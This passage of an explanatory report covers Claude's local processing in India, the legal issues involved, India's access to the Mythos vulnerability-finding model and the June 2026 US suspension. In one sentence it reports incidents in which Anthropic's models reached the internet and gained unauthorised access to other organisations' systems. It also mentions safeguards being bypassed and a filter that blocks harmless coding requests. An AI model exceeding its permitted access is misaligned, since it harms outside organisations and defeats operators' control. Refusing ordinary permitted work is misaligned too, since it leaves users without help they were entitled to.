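Early customers also mentioned lower latency, meaning a shorter wait. The gain is small for a single question, because a signal takes roughly a fifth of a second to get from Mumbai to the eastern United States and back, while Claude may take several seconds to write its answer. An agent that calls Claude 50 times in a row could save about ten seconds, which a user would notice.

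### What AWS keeps and who can read it

For these three models, AWS should have no copy of the complaint or the summary after the bank receives its answer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the models whose requests AWS stores, and none of the three is on it. AWS also says it designed Bedrock so that its staff can't see requests during processing.

The promise to keep everything in India has an exception for images. If Bedrock's automatic checks detect apparent child sexual abuse material, AWS may store the image, have someone review it and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation. This will almost never affect a bank summarising complaints.

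AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets customers forbid all storage. When it is on, Bedrock refuses any request to a model that requires storage. The setting covers one region at a time, so a bank that sends requests from both Mumbai and Hyderabad has to turn it on in each. An administrator can then stop other employees from changing it.

The terms differ for the more capable Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. AWS keeps all requests to those models and their answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read any that its software flags. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June anyone using Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep the data for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since stopped sharing content with the companies that make the models. The terms improved for customers within months, but they could also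 get worse, so a bank would be wise to read them again for each new model.

The bank itself may well hold the largest store of Claude conversations. Bedrock can log every prompt and answer for the customer, and Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* recommends keeping at least 30 days of activity to investigate misuse. A bank's auditors will probably want a longer record. If the bank copies those logs to a monitoring service in Singapore, the complaint leaves India even though Claude processed it in Hyderabad.

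These descriptions of storage and access come from AWS, and a customer can't inspect the servers to confirm them. Large banks rely instead on contracts and outside auditors, as they do for other cloud services.

### Requests that can still leave India

If the profile's name begins with "global" instead of "in", AWS may process the request in any of its commercial regions worldwide. The sample code in AWS's *Claude Opus 5* uses the global profile, so a developer who copies it unchanged may have requests processed outside India. Administrators can prevent this by permitting only the India profile. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* advises customers with residency requirements to check the list of destinations rather than rely on the prefix.

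Until the autumn, Indian customers had less choice. In July, the global profile was the only way to use Sonnet 5 from Mumbai or Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5*.

Indian companies can also use Claude through Anthropic's API and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, as Storyboard18 reported in October 2025. Anthropic's October 2026 promise covers only requests sent through the India endpoint on Bedrock, not those sent through its API or Vertex AI.

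It also doesn't cover Claude.ai. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* reports that Ghose described India at the launch as the second-largest market for Claude.ai, but the launch offered nothing to the programmers and students behind that ranking. A company can get local processing for its programmers by setting Claude Code to send requests through Bedrock, but a Pro subscriber has no such option.

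It is unclear whether newer models will follow. The October launch did not include Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after Opus 5. AWS warns that at least one of the profiles offering Opus 5 will have a narrower selection of models and might not get new ones. It doesn't specify which, but the profiles for the smaller markets, India and Australia, seem more likely than the American one. A bank that builds on the India profile may therefore have to choose between using an older model in India and sending requests abroad to use a better one.

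### What Indian law requires

India's general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, does not require companies to keep personal data in the country. Section 16 allows them to send it abroad for processing unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. The section does not override stricter rules in other laws.

The government gave itself further powers in the rules it issued under the Act in November 2025. It can set conditions for making personal data available to a foreign state, and it can order the most important data handlers, which the Act calls "significant data fiduciaries", to keep specified kinds of data in India. Section 16 and most of the duties on companies take effect only in May 2027, under a timetable published at the same time as the rules.

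India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), is stricter about payments. Its April 2018 circular requires companies that run payment systems to store the full details of each transaction only in India. For the foreign part of an international payment, they may also keep a copy abroad.

The circular is about storage. In 2019 the RBI explained that companies may process payments abroad if they bring the data back to India and delete it abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. Lakshmi T notes that some banking records and identity documents have their own local storage rules.

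Lawyers could disagree about how the payment rule applies to Claude. If a bank sends the complaint about a failed payment through the global profile, a server in Ireland might hold the transaction details for a few seconds and then delete them. One lawyer could argue that this is temporary processing, which the RBI allows. Another could reply that the RBI was writing about companies that carry out payments, and never gave general permission to send transaction details to an AI model. A bank can avoid this dispute by using the India profile.

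Much of the demand for local processing therefore seems to come from caution. The Act holds a company responsible for what its suppliers do with personal data, and the fine for inadequate security can reach Rs 250 crore (about $26 million). A compliance officer who approves foreign processing takes a risk with little to gain personally, and the government could tighten the rules later. It is also much easier to tell a regulator that the data stays in India than to explain inference profiles.

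Mohit Kapoor, Mahindra Group's chief technology officer, says the Act has made data sovereignty "a business imperative". That is probably how Indian companies feel about it, but it overstates the law, which permits transfers by default.

Local processing doesn't by itself make a use of AI lawful. eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* makes this point about OpenAI's models, and it also applies to Claude. A bank that processes data only in Mumbai can still break India's privacy law, for example by using customers' data for a purpose they never agreed to.

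### Which customers are using it

Business Standard and Shinde name several organisations, but they are at very different stages.

| Organisation | What the announcements say | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance, CRED | Tested local processing before the launch | Trial |
| National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) | "Is building" AiNxt, a platform for AI agents, with Claude | In development |
| Mahindra Group | Local processing lets it "scale Claude across the Group" | Planned expansion |
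| TCS | Sees growing demand from regulated industries | Selling to clients |
| Axis Bank, IndusInd Bank, Godrej Industries | Already used Claude in August | In use before local processing existed |

NPCI is the most interesting of these organisations because it runs the UPI payment system and the RBI's storage rule applies to it directly. But its statement describes AiNxt as a platform for bringing AI to "enterprise scale", which could mean internal work such as writing software, so it is not evidence that Claude handles UPI payments. Rediff's *Why Anthropic's Claude AI Is Now Processing Data Within India* (2026) does not distinguish between stages of adoption, and describes Reliance, CRED, TCS and NPCI together as "already leveraging or building with" the new service.

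The two banks were using Claude in August, two months before the India endpoint opened, so Indian rules evidently did not keep banks away from it altogether. They may have used it for programming or other work that didn't involve customers' details. If so, local processing would let them use it for more sensitive tasks.

Free Press Journal reports that Ghose said at the October launch that the service could let customers resume projects they had paused while waiting for local processing. Sandeep Dutta, who heads AWS in India and South Asia, went further and said data residency decides whether AI stays in pilots or reaches full production. Both are selling the service. Ghose's claim is believable, since a ban on foreign processing would stop a project however good the model was. Dutta's claim is too strong, because a bank also has to establish that the answers are accurate, connect Claude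 to old systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Processing requests in Hyderabad doesn't help with any of these.

### American law on Indian servers

Rediff reports that Claude's processing now takes place "within the country's jurisdiction". The processing is also subject to US jurisdiction, because AWS and Anthropic are American companies and a US court can order them to act wherever their servers are.

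Congress made this explicit in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after Microsoft fought a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The law requires cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored. Investigators normally need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of messages. A customer's nationality does not by itself exempt the data, and a court can forbid the company from telling the customer about the order. So even if an Indian bank had all its requests processed in Mumbai, its supplier could still be required under US law to hand over data it holds or controls.

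The American government can also cut off the service. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide for almost three weeks after a US directive, and servers in India would not have kept them available. I think the risk of losing access is the more serious half of the objection, because encryption and deletion do nothing to reduce it.

AWS has a good reply on disclosure, because a company can hand over only what it has. For these three models, AWS keeps neither prompts nor answers, and Anthropic never receives them. An American investigator who wanted last month's complaint would have to look elsewhere, most likely in the bank's own files. If those files are on AWS, the CLOUD Act applies to them whether or not the bank uses Claude. The bank can protect them by encrypting them with keys that only it holds.

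The reply is weaker for future requests, because Claude can't summarise a complaint that stays encrypted. AWS says its staff have no way to see the text during processing, but it is uncertain whether an American court or intelligence agency could make AWS change the system. The risk is probably tiny for a bank's customer complaints, but a ministry preparing for trade talks with the United States should take it more seriously.

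Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that Claude can now run inside a customer's own data centre. The customer supplies the space and power, and prompts stay within its security perimeter. Interested companies include Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. But AWS still installs and operates the equipment, and the model is still Anthropic's, so both companies remain subject to American law.

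An organisation that needs full control would have to run a model with downloadable weights on servers that it or another Indian company operates. No foreign supplier could switch the model off or be ordered to disclose the organisation's requests. But the model would be less capable than Claude, and the organisation would have to pay to run it. Most banks would lose more than they gained, but an agency that has to keep working through a dispute with the US government could reasonably keep such a model as a backup.

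## The Indian government: access to the strongest models and a planned laboratory

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Indian banks, payment companies and ministries worried about what attackers could do with it, but also wanted to use it to find weaknesses in their own software. CERT-In, the national agency that responds to computer security incidents, had access by early November, after months of talks with Anthropic and the US government. In December Anthropic announced a small laboratory that will apply its models to public services in India.

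### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is unusually good at programming. A model skilled enough to rewrite a large program can also find its mistakes, some of which would let an attacker steal data or take control of a machine. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that Mythos Preview has found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

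Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to the model so they can check their software before attackers do. Anthropic started it with companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them.

By the start of June, after roughly two months, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic now considers checking, reporting and fixing the flaws to be the slow part, and many partners also use Mythos to write the fixes. A government that gets access still needs engineers who know its old systems well enough to repair them safely.

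The main argument for early access is that it gives the government time to fix security flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Such models also reduce the skill an attacker needs. *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a policy brief from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, cites Anthropic's statement that its engineers could use Mythos without formal security training. A ministry that finds a flaw in its tax portal in July has some months to fix it before a criminal with a similar model finds it.

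### Alarm in Delhi and Mumbai

India's payment companies were among the first to ask for access to Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported on 17 April, ten days after the announcement, that Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which runs the payment app Paytm, wanted to test their own systems with the model. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* reported that Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, wrote to Anthropic asking it to include Indian firms. The first group of partners was mostly American and included no Indian company, although Razorpay was already a Claude customer.

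Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the threat "unprecedented", ThePrint reports, and the government told banks to secure their systems. M. Nagaraju, the senior civil servant responsible for financial services, called Mythos both a threat and an opportunity for financial technology. On 26 April CERT-In issued a high-severity warning about the most advanced AI models. An official at the electronics and IT ministry, MeitY, said the government was already talking to Anthropic about access.

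India also began testing without waiting for the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported in late May that India was checking some of its most sensitive public-facing financial and government software, with Infosys and TCS among the companies involved. Infosys wanted to prepare fixes for Finacle, its widely used banking software. Officials described these as tests of how vulnerable the software was to Mythos, but the testers didn't necessarily have Mythos. Later government statements suggest that they, or at least CERT-In, used other models.

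### The June suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, nearly 3 am on Saturday in India, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

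Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and that they could find the same flaws Fable 5 was reported to have found. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order had not come through a transparent legal process.

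The American government said less in public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and presented the result as good for American leadership in AI. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes his post.

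The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Users had been without the model for almost three weeks, a little longer than the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. The government had approved its return to some US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to other partners, including those abroad.

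The immediate loss was small for most Indian users. They had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, and Anthropic's other models all stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the public model that handles requests blocked by Fable's safeguards. Indian organisations with access to Mythos Preview presumably kept it, because the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic did not say how many people in India lost access.

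Some customers elsewhere did leave. Lakshmi T reports that Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Neither example shows whether Indian developers did the same.

The stricter filter Anthropic trained to get Fable 5 back had a less obvious but longer-lasting effect. Anthropic says it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Indians use Claude for this kind of work more than people in any other country Anthropic has measured, so they probably ran into the filter more often than the average user. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so users still get an answer.

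### When did India get access to Mythos?

According to some published accounts, Indian government agencies were using Mythos in early June, but the civil servant in charge of the negotiations said in July that the government was still waiting for access.

| Date in 2026 | Who said it | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic | Glasswing will add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, once each meets its security requirements |
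| 3 June | Unnamed senior officials | Several Indian organisations in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance have access |
| 6 June | Unnamed sources | Government agencies and private firms have access, fewer than ten in total |
| 3 July | S. Krishnan, MeitY secretary | India is in talks with the US to get access |
| 13 July | S. Krishnan | The process is still under negotiation, and CERT-In is using other models |
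| 3 November | Unnamed IT ministry sources | CERT-In has access and will start slowly |

Anthropic did not name any countries when it expanded Glasswing on 2 June. The Financial Times reported India's inclusion, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Indian officials confirmed it the next day, and Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026) adds that the group did not include the big IT services companies. Asia Insurance Post's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that government agencies were given access, but its sources did not name them and Anthropic did not immediately reply to questions.

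Confusion between selection and access in the June reports would explain much of the conflict. Business Today (2026) reported on 3 June that the new organisations would have to pass security checks before they could use the model. SuperKalam's *Key cybersecurity agencies set to get access to Anthropic's Mythos*, a summary of a newspaper story for people preparing for civil service exams, lists CERT-In and NCIIPC, the agency that protects critical infrastructure, among those "set to get" access. But its first line says Anthropic "grants" them access, which shows how selection could be reported as access.

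The US order came six days after the report about government agencies. It did not cover Mythos Preview, but it made Washington's approval much more important for any foreign government that wanted Anthropic's strongest models. On 13 July, Krishnan described a formal process being negotiated with the US and the companies, and acknowledged that American export restrictions were a hurdle. The controls on Fable 5 had ended by then, but Anthropic still needed to agree with the US government on wider access to Mythos 5.

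Most likely, Anthropic selected several Indian organisations in June, some private ones got Mythos Preview fairly soon, and CERT-In had to wait until the autumn. The accounts still conflict over whether any government agency had access earlier. If one was using Mythos on 6 June, it is odd that Krishnan didn't mention it in July, yet Lakshmi T still counted government agencies among the users in mid-August. Krishnan was speaking on the record about his own ministry's work, so his account deserves more weight than the anonymous ones. But another ministry's agency could have had access without his mentioning it.

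### Testing with weaker models

While it waited for access to Mythos, CERT-In set up what Krishnan called a "war room", an isolated environment where its staff used other AI models to look for flaws in software and fix them. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that he described this as a dry run. The staff could settle how to check a model's findings and who should make each repair, so that they would be ready when access came. *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats* (Aryan, 2026) reported in the same month on the case for the government to "act as one unit" against threats from the newer models.

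Krishnan seems to have used his best-known figure, 60% to 70%, for two different things. On 3 July he said that existing models could carry out 60% to 70% of the testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, according to IANS, he said that substitute models had 60% to 70% of Mythos's capabilities.

The difference affects how badly India needs Mythos. Suppose CERT-In has a list of 100 checks to run on a payments system. If other models can run 65 of them properly, the agency knows which 35 have to wait. If the other models can run all 100 but are only 65% as good at finding flaws, the agency finishes the list without knowing which flaws it missed. These are quite likely to include the most dangerous ones, which are often the hardest to find. Neither report explains how the ministry arrived at the figure, so it is best read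 as a rough judgement that the existing models were useful and Mythos would be better.

CERT-In remained cautious after getting access. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes IT ministry sources as saying the agency would "slowly route anything we want to test", because the cure should not be worse than the problem. The article's summary adds that CERT-In is using limited data in an isolated environment. Anthropic has not publicly described the arrangement, and the reports don't specify whether CERT-In has Mythos Preview or a newer version.

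The agency has good reasons to go slowly. To check a system thoroughly, it has to give the model the system's code, and the model returns a list of the system's weaknesses. If the model runs on an American company's servers, both the code and the list pass through them. The model's own behaviour is also a risk. Lakshmi T reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An agency can prevent most of the damage from a similar incident by testing a copy of the software that is cut off from the live service.

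### Services for citizens

Anthropic also works with the central government on services that people use every day. Its partner is the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), a part of MeitY that runs DigiLocker, an app in which Indians keep official documents. Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is helping NeGD modernise how it builds and deploys citizen services. The article doesn't name a service that has changed as a result, so it is too early to say what the work has achieved.

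Anthropic also promised to support Modi's aim of training one crore (10 million) citizens in AI skills. In August it certified close to 5,000 people, about 0.05% of that target, all in its network of partner companies. They probably work for firms that sell Claude, so they aren't the citizens who most need the training.

This work puts MeitY in an awkward position. The ministry oversees CERT-In and NeGD, so it wants Anthropic's best models and help from its engineers. It is also preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation that will cover safety and deepfakes. Ministry sources told Free Press Journal that they would rather let the regulators of individual industries set stricter rules where the risks are higher, since a strict rule from MeitY would affect everyone. That position is sensible, and it also suits companies like Anthropic. Nothing in the coverage suggests that access was a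 reward for it. Still, MeitY may find it harder to be tough on Anthropic later if it comes to depend on the company's goodwill for its cyber defences.

### The planned laboratory

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, announced the laboratory on 3 December 2026, during a three-day visit to India. He met Krishnan in Delhi and joined a discussion at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, where researchers use Claude in work on antivenom. The lab should start in early 2027, with what Anthropic describes as a small team of local engineers.

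In *Anthropic to Open an Applied Frontier AI Lab in India*, Faisal (2026) explains that the lab's engineers will apply Anthropic's existing models to problems chosen by Indian institutions and won't do open-ended research. "Frontier" describes the models they will use, though the name "applied frontier AI lab" could suggest that the company will develop new models in India. Faisal reports that the lab will have staff in both Bengaluru and Delhi. Being in Delhi should help, because central government departments are there and the engineers will need to work in person with the people who run the systems.

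The lab will first work on a few projects with central and state agencies, research institutions and nonprofits. Hindustan Times reports that government portals could be among the first. Other possibilities include cyber defence and help for health workers, farmers and teachers in their own languages, which would extend what several nonprofits already do with Claude.

A portal is a good first project because so many people struggle with the existing ones. A widow in rural Bihar who wants to apply for a pension may have to find the right scheme among dozens, read the conditions in formal Hindi or English, and upload documents in the right format. Claude could ask her a few questions in her own language and tell her which form she needs. But if it wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, and no official will know about the mistake. The engineers would need to check its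 answers against each scheme's rules and make sure that a refusal always comes from an official who can explain it.

Cuéllar said that Anthropic was "starting small" and would help spread what works to millions of people. A few engineers can build a good prototype with one department, but running it across India's states takes money, trained staff and someone accountable for mistakes. The system also has to keep working after the engineers move to another project.

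Anthropic has not disclosed the lab's budget, the number of staff or who will lead it. Pandit, the head of applied AI for India, would be an obvious candidate, but the lab could also report to Cuéllar or to an engineering team in San Francisco. Ghose's role is also unknown. Prokerala's report of the announcement quotes only Cuéllar, though a lab that works with Indian ministries will presumably involve the managing director for India. Until Anthropic publishes at least the headcount, it is hard to tell whether the lab is a serious commitment or only a few people.

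### Relying on an American supplier

Krishnan argues for using American models on practical grounds. He says Mythos can find weaknesses in common software that have gone undetected, or that nobody fixed because the repair was too expensive or seemed unimportant. Attackers will use the best model they can get, so a defender with a weaker one is at a disadvantage. Nasscom and the payment companies asked for access for much the same reason.

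At the Global Fintech Fest in September, Ghose said that businesses and developers could create their own services on the AI platform that the National Payments Corporation of India is building on Claude, Mathrubhumi reports. This would extend the benefits well beyond one organisation, but it would also make more companies dependent on Claude. A small lender that builds on the platform, for example, would rely on Claude without having signed a contract with Anthropic.

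Some Indian officials were uneasy about this before the June suspension. They argued that AI for banking, telecoms and critical infrastructure can't run on servers abroad because of the legal and security risks, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local processing is available for three of the public models, which partly addresses these concerns but wouldn't prevent another American order to withdraw a model.

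Changing to another American company wouldn't have helped much in June either. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic has also had a long quarrel with its own government. Lakshmi T reports that in February President Trump barred the federal government from using Claude, and the defence department labelled Anthropic a danger to its supply chain. Anthropic is fighting that label in court. To improve relations, it promised the US government early access to its most powerful new models and computing power to test them. India has to hope that the two sides stay on good terms, and it has little influence over either.

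The Indian government is funding an alternative to foreign models through the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024 and which has a budget of about Rs 10,370 crore over five years. In 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, to build a large language model in India. No foreign government could order Sarvam to cut off an Indian ministry, and because Sarvam's main market is India, it has a strong reason to support languages such as Kannada and Odia well.

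Keeping up is difficult because of the cost. The mission's five-year budget, which also has to cover computing, data and training, is about $1.1 billion at 95 rupees to the dollar. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single funding round in February 2026. An Indian model built on the mission's budget can be very good at Indian languages and ordinary questions, but it is very unlikely to match Mythos at finding software flaws in the next few years. Downloadable Chinese models are stronger and cheap to use, but a government that has banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020 would be hard to persuade to use them.

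*The Making of a Mythos*, a paper from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute funded by the Indian government, gives more attention to the systems under attack. It accepts that access to models like Mythos is unequal, and recommends that India update or replace the old software in its critical infrastructure. These repairs are slow and expensive, but they help against every attacker, whichever model they use, and no other country can withdraw them.

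The June suspension would have disrupted citizen services more than cyber testing. If CERT-In had lost Mythos for three weeks, it would have delayed some tests, but the flaws it had already fixed would have stayed fixed. A pension portal that ran only on one of the withdrawn Claude models would have stopped answering people for those three weeks. India therefore has good reason to look for flaws with the strongest American model it can get, even if access is uncertain. For public services, where a somewhat weaker model will often do, the government should be able to switch suppliers within hours. The new lab's engineers could make that easier by testing each service with a second model, Indian if possible, before it opens to the public. Anthropic has no commercial reason to suggest this, so the departments would have to insist on it.
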